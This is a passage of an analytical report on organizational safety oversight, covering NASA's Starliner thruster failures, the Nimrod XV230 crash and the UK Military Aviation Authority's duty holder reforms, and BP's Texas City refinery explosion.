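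The revision moved the authority closer to the engineers who do the work, which could ease the bottleneck in the MIT model. It also made independence depend more on the center directors, who are outside the program's chain of command but need programs to bring work to their centers. NASA rebuilt the Shuttle integration office, but center safety directors still reported to the center directors, so headquarters never got the full direct control that both investigations had recommended.

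A second model by the same group, which drew on interviews with 44 NASA employees, gave some support for having influential safety staff. In its simulations, giving safety staff more influence over the design of new spacecraft made the final system much safer and slightly increased cost and delay. Very aggressive schedule enforcement shortened development by less than 2 percent and seriously damaged safety.

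### Starliner

The Shuttle retired in 2011, and NASA began paying companies to carry its astronauts. Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with two astronauts on June 5, 2024, for a test flight of about a week. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The thrusters had also had problems on both earlier uncrewed flights. NASA and Boeing got four of the five working again, and the capsule docked.

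NASA had accepted the risk of thruster failures before the launch without finding out why they happened. An investigation team later interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Their report, which The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes in detail, describes a problem similar to one in the Columbia case. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe to bring the crew home, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. People who raised doubts struggled to be heard, and one compared it to "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto (2026), who had earlier analyzed the Columbia disaster, sees many of the same problems here and quotes the investigators on a "posture of risk acceptance" among NASA and Boeing leaders.

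After weeks of bitter argument, NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and its astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Another thruster failed on Starliner's way down, leaving only one to control movement in one direction. If that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. Unlike the engineers who worried about Columbia, the people who objected had enough information and influence to keep the question open, although they were treated badly.

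The investigators blamed NASA's "hands-off" contract for limiting what the agency knew about Starliner's development, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*. This was a more extreme version of the 1996 move from oversight to insight, and it had a similar result. A technical authority can refuse to waive a requirement, but it needs the contractor's data to know whether the spacecraft meets that requirement. The investigators also found that the program had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to fly astronauts. NASA (2026) acknowledged that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight.

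The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said in December 2025 that people were unsure who had the authority to decide how Starliner's crew would come home because NASA had not declared a mishap or a serious close call after the capsule docked. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said an early declaration would have made that authority much clearer. NASA declared a mishap, at its most serious level, in February 2026, 20 months after the docking.

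## The UK Ministry of Defence's integrated project teams and the loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people aboard died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the loss, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. According to its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refueling, collected in a bay next to a fuel tank, and ignited on a duct that carried hot air. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, replied that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

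Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, and he worked in Ministry of Defence offices with some ministry staff. But he named and criticized individuals, including two former heads of military logistics. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, had no doubts about his independence. Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's reorganization, which put cost, schedule, support and safety for each type of equipment under one leader. Over the same years, by contrast, the board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted to take technical requirements away from the manager responsible for cost and schedule.

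### One leader for each aircraft

In the 1990s, separate organizations within the ministry handled different parts of buying and supporting equipment, and major projects often ran into serious trouble. In February 1998 the consulting firm McKinsey recommended that a dedicated team manage each project from concept to disposal. It estimated that its proposals together would shorten procurement by 30 to 45 percent and cut lifetime costs by 30 percent. The government adopted the project teams in that year's Strategic Defence Review.

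An integrated project team put engineers, supply specialists, contract managers and finance staff under one leader, often with people from industry. The designers of this structure wanted everyone with a stake in a big decision to help make it, so that a team could weigh price, delivery date, performance and decades of maintenance costs together. They also wanted leaders to have enough authority to act without asking several other departments.

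The ministry moved about 10,000 people into some 130 teams in 18 months. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, judged the change rapid and successful in *Implementation of Integrated Project Teams* (2002). Most team leaders felt they had more power than before, though four-fifths said they could not freely recruit the people they needed.

The auditors examined how the ministry had set up the teams and did not assess whether equipment had become safer. Their list of a team's core roles included an engineer to check that equipment performed as required, but no separate safety role. Each new team set itself targets for cost, time and performance. For example, the Type 45 destroyer team's most ambitious targets were to deliver the ship a month early and cut its running costs by 10 percent.

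Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes three changes, including the move to project teams and the merging of smaller bodies into larger ones. In April 2000 the ministry combined the army, navy and air force logistics organizations into the Defence Logistics Organisation, which employed 43,000 people. The merger made sense for storage and supply, where the three services had duplicated one another's work, but less sense for specialist aircraft parts, some of which now came through a team called Medical and General Stores. Haddon-Cave questioned that arrangement because a seal that did not meet its specification had reached the Nimrod fleet.

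Third, contractors took over more of the work that people in uniform had done. Some officials concluded from this that the ministry needed fewer qualified engineers in senior posts. Haddon-Cave called this view "mistaken and blinkered", because keeping aircraft flying safely is highly technical work that needs qualified engineers at every level.

He considered procurement reform long overdue and did not object to project teams as such. But he criticized the ministry for removing layers of management above the teams to give their leaders more freedom, because a team under pressure to deliver needs stronger outside checks. Some officials had foreseen the problem, and in 1999 a working group on safety proposed a single authority over all defense safety. Its members could not agree on how to organize the authority, and the ministry never created it.

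### Savings the ministry had already spent

The new logistics organization had to meet three savings targets at once. The government cut the defense budget by 3 percent in real terms between 2000 and 2003. It also assumed that the ministry would become 3 percent more efficient every year from 2000 to 2004. General Sir Sam Cowan, the first Chief of Defence Logistics, promised in April 2000 to cut the cost of his organization's work by 20 percent by the financial year 2005–06.

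Cowan chose the 20 percent figure himself and told Haddon-Cave that it could have been 15 or 25. The ministry deducted the expected savings from budgets at the start of each year, so a unit that failed to find them ran short of money. By mid-2002 the organization had started more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had achieved a reduction of only 5.6 percent.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over that September and sped up the cuts, although British forces were in Afghanistan and would soon invade Iraq. He told project teams to reduce the cost of owning their equipment by 10 percent by March 2004 and by another 10 percent a year later. He later admitted he had had "no idea" whether the organization could meet its targets.

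Cowan did not assess how the 20 percent target as a whole might affect safety. He told Haddon-Cave that the target was an aspiration, that he had not simply passed a 20 percent cut on to teams such as Nimrod's, and that managers would assess the risks of each measure separately. Haddon-Cave rejected this defense. Even if each of 900 measures looks harmless, together they can take up most of the time of the people responsible for safety. None of the 12 major risks listed in the organization's business plan for 2003 concerned safety.

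### What happened to the engineers above the teams

In the 1990s, a senior officer, the Chief Engineer RAF, had overall responsibility for the airworthiness (fitness to fly safely) of every aircraft type the RAF flew. Groups that each managed particular aircraft or equipment already existed, but they answered to him on airworthiness. If a non-engineer held a post in the management chain, engineers had to hold the posts immediately above and below it.

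The Chief Engineer also held regular reviews where the officers in charge of an aircraft type had to convince him it was airworthy. One officer recalled that anyone who did not know exactly what was happening to their fleet would "get skinned alive". Over the next few years the ministry removed or weakened most of these checks.

| Post or check | What it contributed in the 1990s | What the ministry did |
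|---|---|---|
| Chief Engineer RAF | One senior engineer responsible for the airworthiness of all RAF aircraft | Abolished the post in 2000 |
| Reviews of each aircraft type | Face-to-face questioning by the Chief Engineer | Stopped holding them after the post had gone |
| Full airworthiness audits | Five officers who sampled real engineering decisions as well as procedures | Held fewer, and relied mostly on checks of procedure until late 2005 |
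| Inspectorate of Flight Safety | Independent inspections throughout the RAF | Folded it in 2002 into a joint center that could audit only the upper levels of command |
| Technical support for aircraft teams | Analysis of faults and maintenance records | Merged it with land and sea support in 2004 |
| Strike Command's Role Office | Analysis of incidents across bases, and advice on airworthiness | Largely wound it down in about 2005 |
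| Senior officer who delegated airworthiness authority to team leaders | A superior close enough to supervise them | Removed this link in April 2005 |

A committee that monitored the airworthiness of fixed-wing aircraft survived, but with less senior leadership. The Chief Engineer had once chaired it, but in June 2004 the chair was a pilot with no engineering background. Officials seriously discussed abolishing the committee that year. In January 2005 the ministry's aviation safety center reported that people saw the airworthiness system as "a confusing and seemingly dysfunctional whole".

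### The Nimrod team leader's job

Group Captain George Baber led the Nimrod team while it prepared the aircraft's safety case. He managed the team's budget, staff and contracts, and had to find its share of the savings. He had to supply enough working aircraft for Afghanistan and Iraq, and keep the 30-year-old fleet flying past its planned retirement in 2006 because its replacement was late. He also held delegated authority for the Nimrod's airworthiness.

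The ministry let team leaders who were qualified engineers choose whether to also act as project engineer. Baber took both jobs, which made him responsible for both good engineering practice and delivery, so a team member who thought a saving was unsafe had to tell the person who needed the saving. Haddon-Cave thought that professional pride would lead most qualified leaders to take both jobs, and that the ministry should not have left the choice to them.

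The letter that gave Baber his authority in November 2003 had 31 paragraphs. It focused on the logistics organization's change program and dealt with airworthiness only in the last paragraph. The officer who signed it oversaw about 25 teams. Baber's first three immediate managers were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could realistically have questioned his engineering judgment. He did not report to an engineer until 2005.

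The director of the US Navy's reactor program also combined technical authority with responsibility for delivery. But he served for eight years, and his technical section heads reported to him separately from the officers managing each project. British officers often changed jobs after two years, and Haddon-Cave found that ambitious ones saw delivering savings as the way to get promoted. Baber had much of the director's power, but far less time and technical support.

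The team mostly did well by the measures its designers cared about. It kept increasing what the Nimrod could do for commanders in two wars. Baber had a growing reputation for his work on airworthiness procedures, and in December 2004 he successfully argued against abolishing the airworthiness committee. He thought safety mattered, but he had too many other things to do.

### A safety case with the fire hazard left open

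A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. From September 2002 the ministry required one for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

In the first phase, BAE Systems identified hazards and entered them in a database. In the second, due to finish in January 2004, it had to assess those hazards and show how to control them. In the third, the project team took over and decided what to do about the risks that remained. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

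BAE Systems handed over its work with 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning they needed more work, and 30 percent "unclassified", meaning it had not rated their severity. Both groups included H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct. Such a fire almost certainly destroyed XV230. In the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

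The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. Baber and the head of the section responsible for the aircraft itself had left much of the work to a relatively junior embedded safety manager, who lacked the experience the job needed and received too little supervision and support. The team signed off BAE Systems' work, then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

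Baber later told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", according to a press report in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He accepted that the grade should have been higher. Three months after that meeting, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

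QinetiQ did not catch these mistakes, even though it was a separate company and had written none of the analysis. It sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the most important handover meeting, and it approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Part of the explanation is commercial. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a presentation David gave with a ministry safety official, draws on Haddon-Cave's evidence that QinetiQ had a tense relationship with the project team. QinetiQ wanted to stay on good terms with the team and avoid losing business, but it was supposed to challenge a customer that could give the next contract to another company. The European Commission's code for AI developers rules out this kind of financial dependence for independent external evaluators.

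QinetiQ's role was also unclear. The project team never properly appointed it to audit the safety case, so in practice it acted as an adviser. In December 2002 another consulting firm, Advantage, had warned the ministry about the title "ISA", which different people took to mean independent safety adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor. An adviser helps the customer complete a safety case, while an auditor looks for reasons not to accept it. QinetiQ could regard itself as an adviser while the team took its signature as evidence that it had audited the safety case.

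A secure contract and a clear role would have made it easier for QinetiQ to object, but would not have ensured that its staff read the reports. After the crash, the ministry reconsidered how it used these advisers, and its equipment and support organization issued guidance on them (DE&S, 2011). According to David, it also ended contracts with some who did not seem challenging enough. This gave advisers a reason to ask harder questions, although the customer still judged whether they were asking enough of them.

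### How much the reorganization explains

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech given four years after his review, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the fire a purely technical failure with underlying organizational and managerial causes. He argued that cuts and constant change distracted Baber and his colleagues from the safety case, and that the ministry had removed the people who might have noticed. A good safety case would have identified the fire hazard, and the ministry could then have dealt with it before XV230 took off.

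The distraction is the best-supported part of this argument. Baber's letter of authority, the targets and many witnesses' testimony all show what his superiors wanted him to spend his time on. The effect of losing each senior post is harder to establish, and Haddon-Cave acknowledged that he could not easily link particular changes to particular consequences. Some changes came too late to matter much. Haddon-Cave judged that the damage was done by the start of 2005, so the removal of the officer above Baber that April cannot explain the faulty safety case, though Baber said it left him feeling "abandoned".

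The organization's remaining checks also failed. In February 2004 auditors described the Nimrod team's safety management as "comprehensive and robust (albeit probably expensive)". Another audit in September 2005 praised how well the team managed its hazard database, which by then contained the wrong rating for H73. Audits in those years mostly checked whether teams followed procedures. An engineer who asked why H73 was tolerable would have been more useful than another such audit, wherever in the organization that engineer worked.

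The hazard had also gone undetected under the older system. BAE Systems' predecessors had introduced the three design flaws behind the fire in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so all three were present during the 1990s, when Haddon-Cave thought central oversight of airworthiness was at its best. The Chief Engineer's reviews might have exposed a bad safety case, but they did not expose the flaws. The ministry's reorganization also does not excuse BAE Systems for concealing how much work it had left undone.

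The ministry received a warning about the Nimrod in July 1998, before it had set up most of the project teams. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety had reviewed the fleet at the request of two senior officers and found too few staff, declining experience and poor morale. The inspectors wrote that the force was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot", and saw a growing conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping old aircraft flying. Officials dismissed their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

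Haddon-Cave treats this report as a warning that managers ignored during the upheaval that followed, but his critics cite it as evidence that he blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, traces the decline to a policy that the RAF's supply branch developed in 1987 and argues that the chief engineers of the 1990s continued it despite repeated internal warnings. According to this account, Baber should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date, and he did more than they had by commissioning one at all.

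A contributor to the forum thread *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)* makes a similar case after reading the 1998 report and a 1992 review of the RAF's Chinook helicopters. He objects that Haddon-Cave praised the two chief engineers in charge while standards were falling, then reprimanded Cowan and Pledger for allowing the decline. A contributor to another thread, *CHART and NART*, says that spending on airworthiness fell markedly in the 1990s.

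The critics are persuasive about when the decline began. The 1998 inspectors, whose findings Haddon-Cave quotes, described serious shortages that the project teams could not have caused. The claim about the 1987 policy is weaker, because the web page summarizes the policy without quoting it. Even if the claim is right, an earlier decline does not clear the later managers, who received the warning, made further cuts and removed senior engineers while the Nimrods aged and were used more heavily.

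If neglect did begin under the chief engineers, restoring their post would not have been enough, because a central engineering authority can lose money and staff to the same budget pressures as a project team. The 1998 inspectors were independent and examined the right areas, but nobody had to act on their findings. Haddon-Cave's recommendation of an independent airworthiness authority led to the Military Aviation Authority and a system of named duty holders.

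That meant another reorganization. Bernard Gray, who reviewed defense procurement in the same year, also wanted extensive changes to the organization that bought and supported equipment. RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* contrasts his proposals with Haddon-Cave's finding that constant change had helped cause the disaster. The civil nuclear industry already had a rule that partly addressed this problem. Since April 2000, licensed nuclear sites had been required to assess how changes to their organization or resources might affect safety. The ministry adopted a similar rule in 2006, the year XV230 crashed.

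## The Military Aviation Authority and the duty holder system

Under Haddon-Cave's reforms, the Ministry of Defence created a regulator outside the delivery line, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), to write the safety rules for military flying and check that people follow them. It also made named commanders within the line, called duty holders, personally answerable for risk to life from flying. A commander responsible for the people aboard, rather than the leader of a project team, now decides whether an aircraft with a known fault is safe enough to fly. The MAA checks how well commanders manage such risks.

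### What the ministry accepted

On December 16, 2009, Bob Ainsworth, the defense secretary, accepted 80 of the Nimrod Review's 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave welcomed the response the same day. The MAA began work on April 1, 2010, with Air Marshal Timo Anderson as its first head, according to DefenceTalk's *New Military Aviation Authority Begins Work* (2010). The MAA combined the separate regulators for equipment, flight operations and airspace. Anderson reported to the Permanent Under Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, rather than through the heads of the armed services or the organization that buys their aircraft.

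The Ministry of Defence (2016) later counted 62 recommendations accepted in full, 18 accepted in principle and four rejected. In two of the rejected recommendations, Haddon-Cave proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", which the ministry thought would cause confusion, and renaming a "Director General Change" as "Director General Stability". The ministry also declined to set up a professional body for safety experts because it preferred to work with existing ones.

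Only the fourth rejection affected who held power. Haddon-Cave wanted the MAA to control the "release to service", which authorizes an aircraft type to fly and sets its limits. The ministry left that control with senior officers in each service who did not run daily flying, and had the MAA check each new release before they issued it. It argued that Haddon-Cave's version was too inflexible and would let operating commands issue emergency clearances on their own. Keeping these approvals with the services also meant that the MAA did not have to audit its own decisions.

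Some of Haddon-Cave's recommendations that were accepted in principle changed more than the rejected ones did. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 review by the MAA External Audit Panel, compares each recommendation with the result. Haddon-Cave wanted the MAA to have protected money and staff, but it had to seek resources through the ministry's ordinary planning process and had never been fully staffed. He wanted it to own every aircraft's safety case, but the ministry gave that job to duty holders. He also wanted project team leaders to stop acting as their own project engineers. Most had stopped, but at least one still did both jobs.

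### Who may accept a risk

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets out the rules for duty holders. There are three levels of duty holder, and two other people can affect their decisions.

| Role | Who holds it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Senior duty holder | The head of each armed service | Appoints the other duty holders and makes sure the safety system has enough resources |
| Operating duty holder | A two-star officer with flying experience | Owns the safety case for each aircraft type in their command |
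| Delivery duty holder | Usually the commander of an air station | Answers for safe flying and maintenance at that station |
| Type airworthiness authority | A named person in the procurement organization | Answers for the airworthiness of the aircraft's design and advises duty holders |
| Operational commander | The officer running a military operation | Can order flights beyond a duty holder's limits, and then owns the added risk |

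Duty holders at every level apply the same test. A risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of any further safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It must also be "tolerable", meaning that society would accept it in return for the benefits. The ministry rates risks to life on a common four-by-four grid, and the most senior duty holders are responsible for the most serious risks. If a risk fails the test, the duty holder must stop routine flying.

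Duty holders are also commanders with missions to deliver, which can conflict with their responsibility for safety. The rules deal with this conflict by setting up a separate chain for safety, which runs from the station commander to the defense secretary. Duty holders' military superiors can tell them what to achieve but may not try to influence their decisions about air safety. The service chief picks the duty holders, and the MAA must endorse each one as qualified. However, the ban on influence protects their prospects less well than their decisions, because their service still controls their careers.

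### A cracked bracket

Suppose a technician on a helicopter squadron finds a crack in a bracket that supports a fuel pipe. She files a report in a database that the MAA can also read. The station commander, who is the delivery duty holder, has her chief engineer inspect the station's other 11 helicopters. He finds cracks in two of them, and the commander grounds all three aircraft.

Other stations fly the same helicopter, so she calls the operating duty holder. He asks the type airworthiness authority how dangerous the crack is. After consulting the manufacturer, the authority reports that a broken bracket could let fuel spray onto the engine. Inspections every 25 flying hours should catch a crack in time. A stronger bracket would solve the problem but cost £4 million for the whole fleet.

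The operating duty holder can now ground every helicopter of this type, or let the sound ones fly with frequent inspections until the new brackets arrive. The type airworthiness authority's analysis informs this choice but is not enough to decide it, because the choice also depends on what the flights are for.

The procurement organization then proposes to delay the new brackets for a year to save money. The operating duty holder thinks a year is too long to rely on inspections. He can record a formal objection, which stays in the budget process, visible to the MAA, until someone resolves it. If the ministry overrules him, a named person of at least two-star rank or its civilian equivalent has to take responsibility for that decision. Even then, nobody can make him accept the risk. He can ground the fleet or take the matter to the head of his service, who might find the money elsewhere.

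Two of the helicopters are abroad and due for inspection, but the officer running the operation needs them to evacuate wounded soldiers. He can order them to fly anyway, but he is then responsible for the extra risk and has to justify his decision to the duty holder as soon as he can. Such exceptions should normally last no more than 72 hours. If the officer and the duty holder disagree about a planned exception, the dispute can go as high as the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

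The MAA can audit the inspections, order work on the aircraft, or prohibit flying if the duty holders are not controlling the danger, but it does not decide whether any of these flights is worth the risk.

The new system splits the jobs that George Baber combined on the Nimrod team among people who can say no to one another. *The Military Aviation Authority's Approach to Defence Aviation Risk Management* (Carr and Allan, 2012) describes the main change as making those responsible for the people at risk also responsible for the risk to their lives. These duty holders have a strong reason to ask questions, but they still depend on engineers elsewhere for many of the answers.

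### What the auditors found

An outside panel audited the MAA in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and in the second audit judged it effective and fit for its purpose. The third audit (MAA External Audit Panel, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the system worked in practice. That year, the panel's nine members included civil aviation and workplace safety regulators and officials from the French and German military aviation authorities. They found that duty holders understood and welcomed their role. Every duty holder the panel interviewed said they would feel vulnerable without the MAA.

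This is good evidence that commanders had accepted the system, but weaker evidence that it had made flying safer. The panel spent five days on its main visit and relied mostly on interviews and documents. It also noted that junior officers like to appear enthusiastic about whatever their superiors favor, which makes safety culture in the military hard to measure.

The panel was most worried about how the MAA used its information. People filed about 13,000 safety reports a year, more than the MAA's staff could properly analyze. The MAA kept its risk assessments in a separate database that could not exchange data with the one that held the reports.

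In July 2016 a Yak-52 aircraft on a flight for the Empire Test Pilots' School crashed in Wiltshire, killing one of the two pilots. The panel criticized the MAA because its risk database had not predicted this accident, or serious problems with two other aircraft, the Sentry radar plane and the Tutor trainer. Missing the crash is weak evidence of a flaw in the database, since no database can predict every crash. The Sentry and Tutor cases are stronger evidence, because MAA staff knew about those problems and were working on them, but months later the database still showed nothing wrong. The panel said this partly resembled the situation before the loss of the Nimrod.

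A shortage of staff made matters worse. The MAA had temporarily suspended its oversight of 32 organizations that manage airworthiness and 27 that maintain aircraft, apparently including some that worked on the Sentry. Its military staff changed jobs every 15 to 24 months.

In 2015 the ministry placed the MAA inside a new Defence Safety Authority, which also regulates ships, land vehicles, nuclear work, explosives, fire safety and medical services, and investigates accidents. Commanders told the panel they feared the wider organization would reduce the MAA's attention to flying. A three-star officer now heads the larger body, and the MAA has a director below him. But Haddon-Cave had wanted a full-time three-star officer for aviation alone.

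The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) rates safety in the Royal Air Force's command as "moderate", the second-highest of four grades, and in the navy, the army, and the cyber and special operations command as "limited", the grade below. Aviation has had a strong regulator and duty holders for longer than most other military activities, which may have helped, but the commands also differ in their equipment and the dangers they face.

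According to the same report, accident inquiries across the armed forces keep finding poor risk assessment, too little training, weak supervision and a failure to use existing safeguards. The clearest examples come from army training on land. Most of these failures happened because people did not consistently apply rules that already existed.

### Paperwork, money and independence

Some people who work under the system think it produces too much paperwork. In 2017 duty holders with several aircraft types told the panel that checking everyone who affected their safety sometimes left little time to command. Others worried that people were maintaining risk registers and diagrams instead of looking for danger. The panel summed up the problem as "hitting the target and missing the point", and the Nimrod's safety case had failed in much the same way.

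The commanders still wanted the MAA to examine real safety problems that their own staff might have missed. They said that the burden had already fallen, and many opposed a proposal for the MAA to audit only the services' own auditors. The panel agreed that the MAA should test actual safeguards as well as procedures, and suggested unannounced inspections because some organizations seemed able to postpone audits at will. The panel also heard that some units relied on the MAA to catch their mistakes. More inspections could increase that reliance if commanders treat a successful audit as proof that they are safe.

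A more serious objection is that duty holders answer for risks they cannot afford to reduce. Under the rules, operating duty holders should have "all the levers necessary", but other people control much of the money. The Defence Safety Authority reports that years of underinvestment in air force buildings and equipment limit what duty holders can do about risk. Air stations depend on a separate infrastructure organization for repairs, which does not always control the budget for the buildings it maintains.

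A duty holder can refuse to fly, which gives even a commander without a budget considerable bargaining power. This power is most useful against an urgent danger such as the cracked bracket, and less useful against gradual deterioration, because no single leaking roof or late inspection justifies closing an air station. A recorded objection at least shows who chose not to fix the problem, but it does not provide the money for repairs.

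Critics also doubt that a regulator inside the ministry can be independent of it. A contributor to the forum thread *MAA Article at AIN Online* asks how the MAA can regulate the "company" it belongs to. The objection has some force, because the ministry sets the MAA's budget and many MAA staff return to the units they inspected. Haddon-Cave wanted the MAA to have offices entirely separate from the procurement organization, but most of its staff moved to that organization's headquarters at Abbey Wood in Bristol.

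The MAA has nevertheless used its power against the services. In the year to March 2026, it stopped all crewed flying at one air force unit and ordered a higher headquarters to improve its own safety checks. Unlike NASA's headquarters safety office before the loss of Columbia, the MAA has its own auditors to check other people's claims, and commanders expect it to act on what the auditors find.

A regulator has a harder time making the ministry spend money. Across all its fields, the Defence Safety Authority began the year with 35 open enforcement actions, added 20 and closed 11. Many concern fuel and gas installations, where repairs take a long time to design and fund.

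In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, Blackburn objected in 2009 that the reforms made officers answerable for releasing aircraft to service but seemed to leave ministers out. Current policy makes the defense secretary accountable to Parliament for safety. That gives Parliament someone to question, although a minister's responsibility for the whole department is much less specific than a station commander's for her helicopters.

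### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The ministry is reorganizing again. Reforms that began in March 2025 divided it into four areas: the central department, the armed forces, the nuclear enterprise, and a group for buying and supporting equipment. The equipment group, under a National Armaments Director, was fully in place by April 2026, according to Defence Online (2026). Before the new structure took effect, the reformers assessed how it might affect safety, which the officials who created the project teams in the 1990s had not done.

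The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (September 2026) puts an executive duty holder above the senior duty holder for some high-risk activities. The executive duty holder can be the leader of one of the four areas. For military flying, that would most likely be the Chief of the Defence Staff. The aviation rules, which the Military Aviation Authority last revised in November 2024, still list only three levels of duty holder.

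The new level could help with the money problem, because area leaders control larger budgets and must provide the resources to reduce risks. If they cannot find the money, the decision can go to the ministry's executive committee and then to the defense secretary. But each extra level makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else has dealt with a risk. Where regulations do not require duty holders for an activity, the area's leader decides whether to appoint them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex C* (2026).

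The Defence Safety Authority is still separate from the four areas' management chains and from the central office that writes safety policy. It can raise concerns with the defense secretary through the Permanent Under Secretary. In its report on the year to March 2026, it warned that if changes to duty holding made responsibility less clear, they could weaken the ministry's control of its most serious risks. It also found that the new arrangements for funding safety work and passing risks upward were largely untested.

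The authority sends its annual findings to the defense secretary and the ministry's board. The Defence Safety Committee, which the Permanent Under Secretary chairs, is supposed to make sure that senior leaders respond. The authority said it had seen little collective action from the committee on its previous report.

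## BP: business-unit autonomy, the Texas City explosion and a central safety function

In the early 2000s the British oil company BP divided its operations into business units, whose leaders had wide freedom to decide how to meet the targets in their annual performance contracts. A limited central staff wrote safety policy and audited the units, but could not make them comply. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. BP gave its central safety staff a higher rank, but in 2010 a blowout at one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. BP then put central safety specialists inside its businesses and gave them the power to intervene.

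### Freedom on safety, orders on cost

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. Amoco had a large central safety staff, including a process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks, while personal safety means preventing everyday injuries such as falls. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP broke up Amoco's central safety organization, which saved money, and gave most of its work to the business units.

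BP's policy listed 91 safety expectations, and each refinery's manager decided how to meet them. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators handled process safety and oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. These embedded safety staff reported through the refinery's safety department to the refinery's manager.

The refinery's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent. Its only safety measure was the injury rate, which did not count deaths. In 2003 BP stopped counting the completion of process safety tasks toward bonuses. Texas City completed 95 percent of those tasks on time in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004.

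Managers had much less freedom over money, because the largest cuts came from above.

| Date | Decision | Effect at Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Amoco repeatedly cut costs | Maintenance spending fell 41 percent |
| 1999 | BP's chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001 | Costs fell about 23 percent in one year, after inflation |
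| October 2002 | BP's head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode" | One plant manager ruled out new training courses, among other savings |
| Late 2004 | BP's refining leaders asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005 | The refinery's manager objected and recovered less than half of the money |

The manager of another BP refinery thought the 1999 cut was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. His independence protected safety, but BP's system relied on each manager being willing to refuse unsafe cuts. Texas City's managers chose to cut costs faster than their competitors.

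### The explosion

On the morning of March 23, 2005, workers restarted a 170-foot tower used in making gasoline. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room's display showed about 8 feet.

The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that BP and Amoco had never connected to a flare, which could have burned it safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor from the liquid, which exploded at about 1:20 p.m. The blast killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed about 120 feet from the base of the stack. It injured another 180 people.

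Over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not looked for it in the computer records. NASA had similarly overlooked the pattern of O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster.

### How the investigators worked

Investigators from the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, arrived the next morning. They tested the instruments, conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and studied computer data from five years of startups. They modeled their inquiry on the Columbia investigation, so they examined decisions in London as well as mistakes at the refinery.

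In August 2005 the agency urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. BP formed and funded the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its 11 members included Frank Bowman, the former director of Naval Reactors, and Nancy Leveson of MIT, who had helped analyze NASA's technical authority. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the refineries' workers, held public meetings, and had engineers review each site.

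The Baker Panel had weaker evidence about BP's board. It never met the directors and saw only parts of their safety committee's minutes. It also lacked detailed records of what each refinery had asked to spend, so it could not say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety.

### Who knew, and who could act

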